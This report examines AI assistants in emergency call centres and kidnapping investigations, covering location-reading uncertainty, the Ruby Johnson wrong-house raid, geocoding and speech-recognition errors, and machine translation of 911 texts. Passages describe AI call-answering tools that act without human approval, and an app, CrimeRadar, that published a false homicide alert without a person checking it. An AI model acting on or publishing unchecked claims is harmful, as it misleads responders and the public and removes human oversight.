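# AI Assistants in Emergency Response and Kidnapping Cases: Reliability, Human Oversight and Wrong Location Data

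## How emergency calls and kidnapping cases are handled, and where AI comes in

Police forces, ambulance services and emergency call centres (the offices that answer 911 calls in the United States, 999 in Britain and 112 in most of Europe) now use AI for work that staff used to do themselves. It transcribes and translates calls, answers routine ones, estimates where a phone is or where someone took a photograph, and compares faces and number plates with those the police are looking for. Many of these tools are AI assistants, meaning software built on a machine-learning model that talks with people, or drafts, summarises, ranks or searches for them. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 people who work in emergency communications. The share that relies on AI is lower, because the figure includes centres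 that are only evaluating it.

Most of what these tools produce is an estimate, and the difficulty is deciding whether to act on it. Suppose a system places a kidnapped child in a particular house, and outputs of this kind are right four times in five. If officers force entry every time, then one time in five they will confront a stranger who has no idea why armed people have come. This happened to Ruby Johnson in Denver in 2022, after police relied on a phone's reported location. If officers hold back every time, they will leave a kidnapped child in the house four times in five.

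### An emergency call, step by step

Ramos, a police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the basic process for handling emergency calls has hardly changed since the 1980s. A person answers, types what the caller says into a computer, sets a priority and sends an officer. The call-taker questions the caller and the dispatcher sends the responders, though in many centres one person does both jobs.

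Under the standard set by the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), the American professional body for 911, centres must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. Staff must answer 911 lines before non-emergency lines, and non-emergency lines before office phones, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. In Britain, the telephone company BT takes 999 calls and passes them on. A control room supervisor told the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that her staff cannot redirect these calls.

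Next the call-taker establishes where the emergency is. The network or handset usually supplies an estimate, but the call-taker also has to get an address from the caller and then, as a separate task, verify it by confirming the spelling, asking for cross-streets or checking the map. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a trainee in Nashville who asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on. The trainee later reported a fault in the training software because it gave no credit for verification. A transcript of that call would contain a clear address that could still be wrong.

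Call-takers ask questions from a written protocol, and the caller's answers determine which parts apply. Chen and Ma translated Nashville's protocols into 1,651 requirements that software could check. One requires the call-taker to warn a caller who reports an odour not to use energised equipment.

The call-taker uses the answers to decide how urgent the call is and what kind of help it needs, a step known as triage. British forces use a checklist called THRIVE (threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability, engagement). Norfolk Constabulary's *CCR prioritisation of demand and call grading policy* requires the switchboard call-taker, a contact agent or a sergeant to make the assessment. Police Scotland's *Our new approach* lists four possible results, from "immediate", for a threat to life or an incident in progress, down to advice over the telephone.

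The dispatcher then chooses a unit. The College of Policing's *Using technology to improve contact management* describes one control room where staff have three minutes to send somebody to a 999 call, with a countdown on the screen. Once officers or paramedics arrive, they make the decisions, based on what the call-taker typed and what they can see. An error in the entry can send them to the wrong house or lead them to prepare for an armed man who isn't there.

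### A suspected kidnapping, step by step

A kidnapping often reaches the police as an ordinary emergency call and is handled like any other for the first few minutes. Investigators then take over, and a supervisor or detective judges whether the disappearance looks like an abduction and how much danger the person is in. That judgment affects decisions such as how many officers work on the case and which emergency powers they can use.

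Detectives next look for traces of the victim, the suspect and any vehicle. They ask the phone company for location data. In the United States, federal law lets the company choose to hand over the data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Damien Miller, who leads on missing people for Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, described several search tools in The Independent's *Drones, DNA and AI*. AI systems analyse large amounts of data from phone masts to work out where a person is. Number plate cameras help if the person may be in a vehicle. Video software searches hours of CCTV in minutes for a face or distinctive clothing, and statistical models predict how far a missing person has probably travelled. Miller was describing searches for missing people in general, and he gave no figures for how often any of these tools is wrong.

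Suppose a witness sees a man pull a girl into a grey van and remembers the number plate. An hour later a plate reader, a camera system that reads number plates and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles, reports that plate on a road 30 miles away. The report is a hit, because it matches what the police searched for. It is also a lead, which means someone must check it before the police stop, search or arrest anyone because of it. The camera may have read a B as an 8, the witness may have misremembered a digit, or the van may carry stolen plates. A second plate reader further along the road could catch the camera's mistake, but not the witness's mistake or the stolen plates. If the girl's phone connects to a mast beside the same road at the same minute, the police have an independent check, meaning confirmation from a source that could not share the first one's error.

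Police may also ask the public for help. In the United States, the Department of Justice recommends an AMBER Alert, a broadcast about an abducted child, only when police reasonably believe that an abduction has happened, that the child is in imminent danger and that they have enough of a description to be useful. State or local officials decide whether to issue one. Once issued, the alert brings in new leads of very mixed quality.

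The last step is entry, which a judge ordinarily authorizes by issuing a warrant. American and British law both let officers enter without one if they have good reason to think someone inside needs help immediately. The commander at the scene then decides whether to go in, often within minutes, based on whatever information the earlier steps produced.

### Where the AI tools sit

The most important feature of any of these tools is how much it can do before a person has to agree. A tool informs if it presents a claim without proposing anything. It recommends if it proposes or ranks options and a person chooses. It acts if it changes something for a caller, a responder or a suspect without anyone's approval.

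| Tool | What it does | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | It turns the call into text as people speak, and may flag words such as "gunshot". | Informs |
| Translation | It puts the caller's words into the call-taker's language, and the replies into the caller's. | Informs |
| Call answering | It talks with callers, mostly on non-emergency lines, and gives information or transfers them. | Acts |
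| Triage | It sorts calls by urgency and type. | Recommends; acts if the queue changes without approval |
| Phone location | It estimates a point and a distance around it within which the phone probably lies. | Informs |
| Photo location | It suggests where someone took a picture, from what the picture shows. | Informs |
| Face matching | It ranks stored faces by their likeness to the one in an image. | Recommends whom to look at |
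| Plate matching | It reports when a camera reads a plate on the wanted list. | Informs |
| Case-file search | It finds and summarises passages in reports, tips and old records. | Informs |

Official descriptions blur these roles. In March 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described AI in call centres as a "decision-support tool", which suggests that it informs and recommends. Yet its examples include a centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, where an AI assistant processes up to 40% of the calls on administrative lines. The assistant handles those calls itself, so a caller who gets a wrong answer may never reach a person who could correct it.

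One centre can also use AI tools in different roles. In Norfolk, Virginia, an assistant supplied by Amazon talks to people who ring the non-emergency line, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. A person still answers 911 calls, while other software transcribes and summarises them and alerts colleagues when it detects a phrase such as "not breathing". Sumter County in Florida uses a similar product from Motorola Solutions. In the Independent Tribune's *Artificial intelligence allows 911 operators to dispatch help faster*, the county's 911 coordinator says that a flagged keyword lets staff send responders while the call-taker is still asking questions. The software there only informs staff, but it means they decide earlier, when they know less.

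The Independent Tribune found that AI answers 911 calls directly only in rare circumstances. April Heinze of NENA told the paper that some centres are experimenting with AI to take the hundreds of near-identical calls that follow a large crash or wildfire. The AI asks callers from that area whether they have anything new to report or a different emergency. Triage software is also used in real emergencies. In Seattle, for example, the fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

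Vendors intend to go further. Ben Sanders, who founded Hyper, a call-answering software company that Motorola Solutions has bought, told OFFICER Magazine's *Reimagining 911* that some types of call "don't need human intervention" and could go straight into the dispatch system. Software that did this would be an AI agent, an assistant that can also take actions itself. Its conversation with the caller might be the same as before, but no call-taker would read it before a dispatcher received the job.

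### Two opposite errors

A call centre or police team can act on something false (a false positive) or fail to act on something true (a false negative). Craighead County, Arkansas, had a small case of a false negative when its assistant for non-emergency calls told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* attributes this account to a dispatcher there, who said the error occurred in the system's earliest days.

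Reducing either missed emergencies or unnecessary dispatches tends to increase the other, because both depend on the urgency score above which the centre sends help. In an invented example, a tool scores 1,000 calls, of which 50 are real emergencies. With a low cut-off, the centre sends help to 48 of the 50, but also to 190 callers who don't need it. Raising the cut-off reduces the unnecessary dispatches to 40, but the centre then misses 12 real emergencies instead of 2. Changing the cut-off can't reduce both errors. Reducing both takes a tool that better separates real emergencies from other calls, or more evidence about each call, but collecting that evidence delays help.

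People working without AI face the same choice and have tended to send someone. Duncan (2023) studied call handlers in a British police control room and found a risk-averse culture in which they followed a "just in case" principle, although they still resolved 19% of calls without sending anyone. This caution makes sense when a wasted journey takes up half an hour of a patrol's time. It makes less sense when the journey could end in a forced entry, and even a wasted patrol can delay help if the next caller needed it. The two errors therefore overlap, because a team can't search the right house while it is searching the wrong one.

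### Why agencies buy these tools

Agencies give staffing as the main reason. The usual figure, an average vacancy rate of about 25% in US call centres over 2019 to 2022, comes from a survey by the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch and the National Association of State 911 Administrators, with 774 respondents in 48 states. *America's 911 Workforce Is in Crisis* (2023) describes the result as one in every four positions needing to be filled, but it compares the number of people who left each year with the number of authorised posts, which is closer to a measure of turnover. Under this method, a fully staffed centre that lost a quarter of its staff and replaced them all by December would have a 25% vacancy rate, even though it ended the year with no vacancies.

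Other answers in the survey are firmer evidence of strain. About 36% of centres had fewer posts filled in 2022 than in 2019, and 70.7% were using mandatory overtime to cover gaps. Replacing staff is also slow, since Chen and Ma found that training one recruit can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction. There are signs of improvement, with the trade site Police1 reporting that 74% of centres had open positions in 2025, down from 82% a year earlier. Those figures come from a survey that NENA ran with Carbyne, which sells call-handling software. The 74% can't be compared with the 25%, because it counts a centre with one empty post the same as a centre with thirty.

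Even a single centre's vacancy rate can be hard to establish. Steven Summerlin, who manages 911 in Norfolk, Virginia, told WTKR that vacancies had fallen from about 50% two years earlier to near single digits. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's police chief had told councillors in August 2026 that the centre was short of 16 people out of 83, or 19%.

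The second reason is that the same staff also answer many calls that are not emergencies. The highest US estimates of their share come from companies that sell software to answer those calls. Aurelian says they make up 64% of all calls to dispatch centres, according to the Independent Tribune. Its chief executive told CBS News, in *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, that 70% of an average centre's calls "aren't even 911 calls". Sanders of Hyper says the share is half, and sometimes 60%.

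The non-emergency share of calls varies in agencies' own counts. Norfolk, Virginia, reported more than 100,000 non-emergency calls and more than 130,000 calls to 911 over the same part of 2026, a non-emergency share of roughly 43%. The College of Policing's *Improving force control room services* records that British police received over 12.5 million calls to 999 and over 19.5 million to 101, the non-emergency number, in the year to March 2024, a share of about 61%. The vendors' figures are therefore not implausible, though Norfolk's is well below them. Both official counts go by the number the caller dialled, which doesn't always match the urgency of the call. People ring 911 about barking dogs, and Aurelian's chief executive told the Independent Tribune of a caller who rang a non-emergency line during a power cut because a life-saving medical device had stopped working.

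Agencies report large effects on workload. Lake County in Indiana told CBS News that its assistant had answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, with a staff member checking its work. In Norfolk, Summerlin says the assistant handles over 40% of non-emergency calls. He expects this to shorten emergency response times eventually, but he gave WTKR no data showing that it has.

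## What a location reading does and does not say

A location reading is the estimate of a phone's position that call-takers and detectives work from. It consists of a point, a time and an uncertainty radius, which is the distance from the point within which the phone lies with a stated probability. If a reading gives a radius of 50 metres at 90% for 2.05 p.m., the phone was probably within 50 metres of the point at that time, with a one in ten chance that it was farther away. The reading doesn't identify a building within that area. It also locates only the phone, which a kidnapper may have thrown from a car.

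### How phones and networks estimate a position

In satellite positioning, a phone measures how long radio signals take to arrive from GPS or similar satellites. Each travel time gives the distance to one satellite, and with signals from four satellites the phone can calculate its position and correct its own clock. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by about 300 metres. GPS.gov, the US government's website about the system, puts a smartphone's typical error at about 5 metres under open sky. The error grows near tall buildings, because a signal that bounces off a wall travels further and the phone overestimates the distance. Indoors, the phone may receive no usable signal.

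Wi-Fi positioning works better indoors than satellite positioning. The phone detects the identification numbers of nearby routers and looks them up in a database of where other phones have encountered them. If a family moves house with its router, phones near that router may appear at the old address until the database is updated. The geographer Paul Zandbergen tested the method on an iPhone 3G in 2009 and found a median error of 74 metres over 58 indoor readings, compared with 8 metres for satellite positioning outdoors. Databases have grown since then, so his figure gives the rough scale of the error but may not match a current phone's.

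Most phones now combine these methods. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, reports in *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) that a combination of satellite, Wi-Fi and other phone data located about 80% of wireless 911 calls in 2022, up from 17% in 2017. Those figures come from the three national carriers in six test cities. The combination improves accuracy, but a call-taker who sees only the resulting point can't tell whether it came mainly from satellites or from a router that has moved.

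Cell-tower records are much coarser. They show which antenna a phone connected to and when. The antenna may serve a few streets in a city or many kilometres of open country, and a phone sometimes connects to a distant mast because a hill blocks the nearest one. If at least three masts can pick up the phone, the network can calculate a point by comparing their signals. Zandbergen found a median error of 600 metres for positioning from masts. A small number of American call centres still receive only the position of the mast that took the call. A pin on the map then marks the mast, and the caller could be anywhere the mast serves.

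An internet-address lookup relies on company databases of which internet provider controls each block of addresses and where that provider's customers seem to be. It doesn't measure anything about the device itself. MaxMind, a large supplier, states its uncertainty radius in kilometres, at 67% confidence, and warns customers not to use its data to identify a particular household. A lookup can therefore suggest a city, but it isn't enough to justify visiting a house. To identify the household, investigators normally have to ask the internet provider which customer was using the address at the time.

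All four methods use data from a device or its connection, unlike AI systems that infer a place from a caller's words or a photograph.

### The American accuracy rules

*911 Service*, from the US government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations (the eCFR), gives the rules in force on 13 August 2026. For 80% of wireless 911 calls, a phone company must supply either a point within 50 metres of the caller or a "dispatchable location". A dispatchable location is a street address plus any detail needed to find the caller, such as an apartment number. The company must validate the address before sending it and, where possible, compare it with other location data.

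Call centres prefer a dispatchable location, and companies must provide one where it is technically feasible, but the FCC found that very few calls arrive with one. The industry had planned a national database of Wi-Fi hotspots and beacons at known addresses, but abandoned it in 2020 after problems with testing and too little participation by other companies.

A separate rule covers height, which matters when the caller is in a tower block. For 80% of calls from phones that can measure height, the estimate must be within 3 metres of the phone's actual height. Since 3 metres is about one storey, an estimate that meets the standard can still be one floor too high or too low. National carriers had to offer either height or a dispatchable location across the country by April 2025, and smaller companies had an extra year. Carriers of either size must supply the floor number only if they have it.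 In 2021, three national carriers paid $100,000 each to settle investigations into whether they had met an earlier height deadline.

The required measurement is also awkward to use because companies report height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. A call-taker can't use a height of 212 metres until someone subtracts the height of the ground at the caller's position, and that ground height will be wrong if the horizontal position is wrong. Along a street that rises one metre in every ten, a horizontal error of 50 metres changes the result by 5 metres, more than a storey.

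The Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials, which represents emergency communications workers, told the FCC that few call centres have the resources even to explore using these figures. In March 2025 the FCC conceded that the height information that call centres receive is often unusable, and proposed that companies also report height above the ground. As of August 2026, the rules did not include that change.

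The FCC also asked whether it could reduce the 50-metre limit, which dates from 2015. NENA had warned that a reading within the limit could put a caller "on the right floor but in a building across the street". The limit is unchanged. The FCC's draft *Modernizing the 911 Framework*, circulated in September 2026, would open an inquiry into the whole system of 911 rules but would not itself tighten any accuracy standard.

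The 80% figure is based on test calls that phone companies place from known points in city, suburban and rural settings. The companies then certify that they use the same technology in the same way on their networks. The figure isn't checked against real callers' true positions, which nobody routinely records. The companies' reports on live calls in six cities show which method located each caller, but not how far off the location was. In 2025, the FCC proposed to stop companies from averaging height results across settings. Averaging can hide poor performance among tall buildings, where height matters most.

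A more useful rule for an individual call requires the company to send an uncertainty radius at 90% confidence, but only if the call centre asks for the data and can receive and use it. A centre that has never asked may therefore see a point without a radius, even though the company could supply one.

### What a 50-metre radius covers

A circle with a 50-metre radius covers about 7,850 square metres, or roughly 16 suburban plots of 500 square metres each. It also cuts through plots at its edge, so it would touch about 26 if the plots were square and had no roads between them. Doubling the radius to 100 metres quadruples the area, to about 63 plots. An older outdoor standard, still in the rules for positioning from the network, allows errors of up to 300 metres for 90% of calls, and a circle with that radius covers about 565 plots.

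If a company only just meets the 80% standard, using only points, one caller in five is outside the 50-metre circle. Officers could search all 16 plots and still miss that caller. The 50-metre rule also doesn't limit how far away these callers can be, so some could be on the next street and others across town.

A radius means little without the probability that the true location falls inside it. Each row of the table describes the same estimate, assuming that errors follow a bell curve, spread equally in every direction, and that 80% of them are under 50 metres.

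| Chance that the phone is inside | Radius | Plots of 500 square metres |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 42 metres | 11 |
| 80% | 50 metres | 16 |
| 90% | 60 metres | 22 |
| 99% | 85 metres | 45 |

Android phones report the 68% radius to their apps, while American phone companies must send call centres the 90% radius. A call-taker who compares a 42-metre circle from an app with a 60-metre circle from a carrier could easily conclude that the app is more accurate, even though the two are equally accurate.

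On the same assumptions, the plot under the dot in the middle is the most likely single plot, but the chance that the phone is there is only about 10%. A team that entered the house there on this evidence alone would probably choose the wrong plot. Real errors are often less regular than a bell curve. Some readings are also much more precise than this one, but the dot looks the same however precise the reading is.

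### A stolen phone and Ruby Johnson's house

A location reading can mislead if it covers too wide an area to identify a house, or if it is too old. Age matters most when the device can move. Ten minutes after a reading, a van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour may be more than 8 kilometres away, but the circle on the map will look just as precise. A reading in Denver in January 2022 had both problems.

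On 3 January someone stole a truck from a hotel in the city centre. The owner said it contained six firearms, two drones, $4,000 in cash and an old iPhone 11, according to *Ruby Johnson v. Gary Staab and Gregory Buschy*, a page by the ACLU of Colorado, whose lawyers represent Johnson. The owner looked for the phone with Apple's Find My app, which showed a dot inside a blue circle. The dot was on the house in the Montbello neighbourhood where Johnson, who was 78, lived alone. Colorado Politics' *Appeals court overturns $4 million jury award for elderly woman* (2025) reports that the circle covered several homes on more than one block.

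The owner drove to the house and did not see his truck, though he noticed a garage that could have held it. The next day Sergeant Gregory Buschy of the Denver police gave the case to Detective Gary Staab. By then about 17 hours had passed since the phone's last reading, and Staab raised the delay with Buschy. Police went to look at the house, where they saw only Johnson and noticed nothing suspicious.

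Both officers hesitated to seek a warrant based on the app. Staab consulted a prosecutor, who said she had used the app and thought it reliable. Buschy called the phone's owner, who said it could find a phone "within feet". Neither conversation was an independent check, because the prosecutor and the owner were describing how well the app generally worked, while the circle on the screen showed how uncertain this particular reading was. The only new observation, that nobody could see the truck, was weak evidence against the house being the right location.

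Staab then wrote an affidavit, the sworn statement that police give a judge when they ask for a warrant, and included the screenshot with the dot. Johnson's lawyers argue that the affidavit presented the screenshot as showing the phone inside her house and left out that the app could not tie the phone to any one address. They also say Staab didn't disclose that he lacked training and experience with the app. Colorado Lawyer's *Johnson v. Staab* (2025) records that a deputy district attorney and her supervisor made some changes to the affidavit and approved it, and that Buschy also approved it. A judge then found probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for a search. Four people had approved the search, but they all relied on the same reading, so their agreement added no evidence about where the phone was.

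Because the truck had contained guns, the police sent a SWAT team on 4 January. Johnson had just got out of the shower when police ordered her over a loudspeaker to come out with her hands up, according to the lawsuit as described in KUNC's *A woman wins $3.8 million verdict after SWAT team searches wrong home* (2024). She opened the door in a bathrobe and saw an armoured vehicle on her lawn and men with rifles. Officers pointed guns at her and drove her a short distance away in a police car. The lawsuit says they broke into the garage with a battering ram, although she had explained how to open it, and broke ceiling tiles to reach the attic. They found neither the truck nor anything from it. Johnson developed ulcers, had trouble sleeping and later sold the house.

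Nott, in *$3.76 Million Awarded to Denver Grandmother for SWAT Raid of Home*, blames the raid partly on a "faulty phone tracking app", but the app may have worked as designed. When it sent its last reading, the phone could have been in any of several houses or in a passing truck.

Johnson sued Staab and Buschy under a 2020 Colorado law that lets people sue individual officers for violating the state constitution. On 1 March 2024 a jury awarded her $3.76 million. The total consisted of $1.25 million for emotional and other non-financial harm, $10,000 for financial losses and $1.25 million in punitive damages against each officer.

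She no longer holds that award. On 1 May 2025 the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Announcements* (2025) listed the judgment as reversed and the case as returned to the trial court. The trial judge had told jurors to remove any false statements from the affidavit, add any facts left out, and then ask whether the corrected version would have justified a search. The appeal court held that jurors should correct only errors that an officer made intentionally or with reckless disregard for the truth.

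An officer's understanding of the technology therefore matters. If a detective honestly believes that a dot means an exact address, he may leave out the circle. Under the trial judge's instruction, jurors would put the circle back before deciding whether the police had grounds for a search. Under the appeal court's ruling, if the mistake was merely careless, they would leave the circle out and judge the warrant as if the dot were exact. If the officer had doubts and hid them, a jury could find that reckless, which would weaken his position. Judge Ted Tow, who wrote the ruling, had worried during the hearing that liability for every mistake would discourage people from becoming first responders. The ruling addresses that concern, but it also gives officers less reason to learn what the circle means.

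The Colorado Supreme Court declined to hear Johnson's appeal on 12 January 2026. The officers asked the trial court to decide the case without a trial, and the court refused. The new trial is due to begin on 30 November 2026, according to the ACLU of Colorado.

### Errors that a circle does not reveal

In Johnson's case, the screen showed the uncertainty. Other errors arise when software processes a reading, and the result can still look precise and recent.

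One such step is geocoding, which means turning an address into coordinates or coordinates into an address. Some software estimates a house's position from its number. If numbers on a street run from 100 to 198, it places number 150 about halfway along, but the actual house may be much nearer one end if the plots there are small. When software turns coordinates into an address, it often reports the address nearest to the point, so an error of a few metres can give the neighbour's house instead. Converting a circle to an address can also remove the radius, leaving the call-taker with a house number and no indication of the other 15 plots in the circle. A navigation device can place an address in the wrong spot. The FBI agent who led the raid behind *Martin v. United States* gave this explanation for his team's arrival at the wrong house in Atlanta in 2017.

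Software can introduce errors into thousands of cases before anyone notices. In August 2019, Denmark's director of public prosecutions, Jan Reckendorff, barred prosecutors for two months from using mobile phone data as evidence. The New York Times reported that a police system for converting phone companies' raw records into evidence had omitted some data. Separately, some records linked phones to the wrong masts. The authorities ordered a review of about 10,700 cases going back to 2012. In September, The Guardian reported that Denmark had released 32 prisoners because of the flaws. Their release did not establish that they were innocent or that the data in each of their cases was wrong.

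Some of the Danish errors were easier to spot than others. A careful reader will notice if a record places a phone at two masts hundreds of kilometres apart at the same moment. A missing record creates no such contradiction, and it may be the one that would have supported a suspect's alibi. Data from a second phone would not have been an independent check if it went through the same system, because both sets could have lost records in the same way. Checking the system's output required the phone companies' original records.

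A default value is even harder to recognise, because it looks like a measurement. MaxMind, a company that estimates the locations of internet addresses, needed coordinates to return when it knew only that an address was in the United States. In 2002 it chose 38 degrees north, 97 degrees west, because those numbers were simpler than the coordinates of the country's geographic centre nearby. That point is on a farm near Potwin, Kansas. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in the online magazine Fusion that MaxMind's database placed more than 600 million addresses there.

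For years the farm's residents received visits and accusations over things that strangers had done online. Hill reported that the visitors included FBI agents, tax collectors, police looking for runaway children and ambulance crews looking for suicidal veterans. Two agencies using the same database would both have received the farm's coordinates, and might have taken their agreement as confirmation. After Hill contacted MaxMind, the company moved the default point to a lake.

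The database needed to label the result "somewhere in the United States". A more precise coordinate would not have helped, since 38.0000 and -97.0000 already look exact to within about 10 metres. Emergency software needs a similar label whenever it uses the centre of a town, the position of a phone mast or a caller's billing address in place of a measured location.

### What the person deciding should see

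A call-taker or commander may have only seconds to look at a map, so the most important information must be on the first screen. The map should show the whole area where the device may be, with any dot less prominent than the area around it. The probability should appear beside the radius, using the same percentage for every source. If one system reports a radius at 68% and another at 90%, the software should convert them to the same percentage when it has enough information, and otherwise show which percentage each one uses.

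The software should show the reading's age in minutes or hours and keep it updated, because "17 hours old" is harder to miss than a date and time in the corner of a screenshot. For a phone that may be moving, the software could also draw the area it might have reached since the reading, though that area would quickly become too large to search.

The screen should show the source of the location, such as satellites, Wi-Fi, a single mast or an internet-address database, and clearly mark default values. American phone companies already have to record the positioning method for each live 911 call and give it to call centres on request. When the software converts a point into an address, it should keep this information attached and also show the original point so that someone can check the conversion.

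Finally, the screen should list the other addresses inside the area, or their number if there are too many to list. For a 60-metre circle on the suburban street in the earlier example, it might read: "Phone probably within this area (90%). Reading 22 minutes old, from Wi-Fi. Nearest address: 14 Elm Street. About 21 other addresses are also possible."

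## Locations worked out by AI from speech, text, images and data traces

A phone's location reading comes from measuring radio signals, but AI tools can infer a location from what a caller says, what a photograph shows or what traces a person has left online. Emergency services need these inferences because a phone's position is little use when the caller is reporting a fire across a valley, and a kidnapper's photograph may carry no location data.

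A measured location is usually somewhere near the phone, so an uncertainty radius describes the likely error fairly well, but an inferred location is often either right or in another place altogether. Suppose a caller says "12 Mill Lane" and the county has three Mill Lanes. Software that picks the wrong one may be 20 kilometres out, and a circle around the chosen house won't show the dispatcher the other two. A list of all three would be more useful, but a tool may show only one. Software built on a language model can also state "This is 12 Mill Lane" just as confidently when it guessed the address from the brickwork in a picture as when it read it from a sign.

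### From a spoken address to a point on the map

Software turns a spoken address into coordinates in three steps. Speech recognition converts the sound into text, extraction picks out the address, and geocoding looks it up on a map. In a hypothetical case, a woman calls because someone is breaking into her home at 40 Alder Court, and the recognition software writes "40 Elder Court". Extraction correctly picks out that address, and the geocoder finds it on the other side of town. If the town had no Elder Court, the lookup would fail and the call-taker would ask again. Because the street exists, the dispatcher sees a precise point on a stranger's house, with no warning that the address is wrong.

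Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested the recognition step on 15 speech models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. People in the United States recorded short sentences containing San Francisco street names, such as "I'm on Geary", and the models' average error rate was 44%. This excludes harmless spelling variants such as "Almany" for Alemany. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company blog post about the research, gives a lower average of 39%, from 2,262 recordings of 78 speakers. The researchers also calculated how far the wrong names would send a driver, and found that the distances were twice as large for people whose main language isn't English as for people whose main language is.

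Real callers give the software more information, since they add house numbers and cross-streets and can repeat themselves, but panic, background noise and poor connections make their speech harder to recognise. Training the software on local names helps. Zhou and colleagues generated fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of street names in varied pronunciations and retrained a model on them. They report that its accuracy rose by nearly 60% relative to its starting point for speakers whose main language isn't English. Many cities publish their street names, so a call centre could ask its supplier to train the software on all of them.

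A buyer may never see figures like these, because speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) points out that this measure counts a lost "the" and a changed digit about equally. If a caller speaks 40 words and the software gets one wrong, the error rate is 2.5%, even if the wrong word is the house number.

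Noise greatly raises the transcription error rate. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a rate of 32.44% for police body-camera audio, although the test covered only 484 words and other recordings could give very different results. In preliminary trials, cleaning the audio with AI noise-reduction software made transcription worse, so audio made clearer for people may be harder for the software to transcribe.

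Extracting a location becomes difficult when callers name a market or a campus building instead of giving an address. *SentinelAI* (2026) describes a design for American 911 data in which an AI agent first compares the caller's words with a list of local landmarks and nicknames. If that isn't enough, the agent searches Google Maps or OpenStreetMap, where members of the public have added many of the names. The design stores the caller's description beside the coordinates, so a dispatcher could see that an exact-looking point came from the words "behind the old bus depot" and ask which side.

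Geocoding can also fail when the address is right. *Wrong yet Confident* (Padilla, 2026) tested three geocoders on 24,501 places in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, where a food-aid programme had recorded GPS positions during deliveries. Each geocoder converted a position to an address, then converted that address back to a position. If both conversions are right, the final position should be close to the original.

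Google's geocoder returned a street address for 13,221 of the places, and for 10% of those the final point was more than 2 kilometres from the starting point. The rate was 0.5% for the other commercial geocoder and 0.04% for the one maintained by volunteers. Across all three, 30 points were more than 10 kilometres out, and all 30 carried the geocoder's strongest precision label and no error message. Of the results that Google labelled "rooftop", its most precise grade, 50.6% passed the test.

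Bayamón is a hard case because some rural addresses there consist of a road and a kilometre marker, which software designed around mainland American addresses handles badly. The test also involves two conversions, while a dispatch system needs only one, from address to map, so the figures don't apply directly to emergency calls. They do show that a precision label can't replace checking the location. A call centre could run Padilla's test on places its crews have already visited, if their vehicles recorded the positions. Comparing two geocoders is a weaker test because they may share a mistake.

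Sometimes the geocoder finds no match, in which case the call-taker at least knows to ask again. *MESSY STREETS* (2026) tested 12 geocoders on addresses as they appear on web pages. The researchers inspected 20 addresses that Nominatim, a free geocoder that uses OpenStreetMap data, had failed to match. It located all 20 once they corrected the wording. Suite numbers, neighbourhood names and route numbers were among the causes of failure. Call-takers ask for such details because crews need them at the door, but including them can make the lookup fail.

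### Texts to 911 in other languages

Translation adds another step before extraction. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a visit two of them made in September 2025 to a 911 centre serving a city of 900,000 people in central Ohio. The centre had begun using machine translation for emergency text messages, and the service was advertised as letting people text in their own language. Two colleagues of Downing, a social worker with a group that supports immigrant victims of crime, tried the service in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali. They used phrases from real text messages, with misspellings and dialect left in.

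The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, which people rarely use in texts, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It could recognise Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Only AT&T customers could send non-Latin scripts, so Nepali speakers on other networks could not text the centre in Nepali that the software would recognise.

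No human translator took part in the exchanges or checked the translations afterwards. The dispatcher saw the original message beside the translation but usually couldn't read the original. The person texting saw neither the translation nor the name of the detected language, and nobody told them that software was translating. If the software got a street name wrong, the only person likely to notice would not see the error. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation to both sides, arguing that the sender is more likely to know some English than the dispatcher is to know some Nepali.

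The case study had only two testers and didn't count errors, so it can't show how often a translation would send help to the wrong place. The centre's staff couldn't have known either, because the supplier had given them no evaluation data. Staff said they always prefer a voice call, for which the city already provides human interpreters. They used interpreters for about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024. But texting matters most to someone who can't safely speak, such as a kidnapped person hiding a phone, who can't easily switch to a voice call when the translation fails.

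### CrimeRadar and police radio

CrimeRadar is an app that uses first-responder audio to "summarize and map potential incidents," according to its App Store description. Software transcribes the radio traffic, generative AI writes a short report from the transcript, and the app maps the incident at the inferred location and alerts users. The company told the Athol Daily News, a Massachusetts newspaper, that it verifies addresses automatically, that other AI systems screen the posts, and that people review particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children. By that account, most alerts go out without a person checking them against the recording.

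In November 2026 the app published a "Fatality Report" about a possible homicide of a man behind an apartment complex in Gillette, Wyoming, at 3:18 p.m. Lieutenant Dan Maul of the county sheriff's office checked the records for Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news site, and found that nobody had died. Deputies had made a traffic stop there at that time and arrested a woman on an outstanding warrant. Checking the address could not have caught the error, because the address was real and deputies were there.

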